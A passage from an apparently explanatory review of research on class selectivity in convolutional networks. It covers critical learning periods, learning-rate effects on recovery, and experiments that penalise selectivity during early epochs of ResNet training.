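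Early training is also sensitive to disturbances unrelated to selectivity. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), networks that began training on blurred images were permanently less accurate if the blur lasted too long. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds that such periods depend mainly on a network's depth and the structure of its data. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists other changes in the first iterations and epochs. For example, small subnetworks emerge that can be trained alone, and training steps become confined to a few directions. A strong selectivity penalty could interfere with any of these changes.

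Ranadive and colleagues call the first epochs a critical period for selectivity, but their networks recovered once the penalty was removed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, offers a possible reason why early training on degraded images does more lasting damage. Pawlak reproduced that damage in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. After 140 epochs the rate was 0.0014, so a network that switched to clean images then could change little. Resetting the rate to 0.1 at the switch almost closed the accuracy gap. When the selectivity penalty ends after four of 90 epochs, the network still has most of its training left to recover, probably at a high learning rate.

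### Needed at first, or not at all?

These experiments strengthen the claim that selectivity is largely unnecessary in trained networks, and extend it from Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to full ImageNet, where modules 4 to 6 could do without much of their selectivity from the second epoch onwards. Ranadive and colleagues point out that their penalty of α = −20 was far stronger than those that had damaged networks in the earlier study. The comparison is uneven because Ranadive and colleagues did not penalise module 7, while Leavitt and Morcos penalised every layer except the output. Even with all those layers penalised, ResNet20 in the earlier study lost little accuracy until α reached about −30.

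The claim is less secure for the first epoch. Moderate penalties did no harm or even raised accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos applied them from the beginning. Only strong suppression that began with the first batch and never stopped did lasting damage to the ResNet-50s. A network may therefore need some early selectivity, or it may only need a short time to learn without such a strong penalty.

The networks trained with the penalty for only four epochs could help decide between these explanations. If their selectivity index peaked after the penalty ended, and accuracy recovered only then, selectivity might be a stage that training has to pass through at some point. If accuracy recovered without a peak, that would count against this explanation.

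The same networks could test another conclusion of Ranadive and colleagues, that the selectivity in modules 4 to 6 of a trained network is left over from the first epochs. If so, networks that never had the peak should finish with a lower index. If they still finish at the usual 0.2 to 0.4, something later in training must produce that selectivity.
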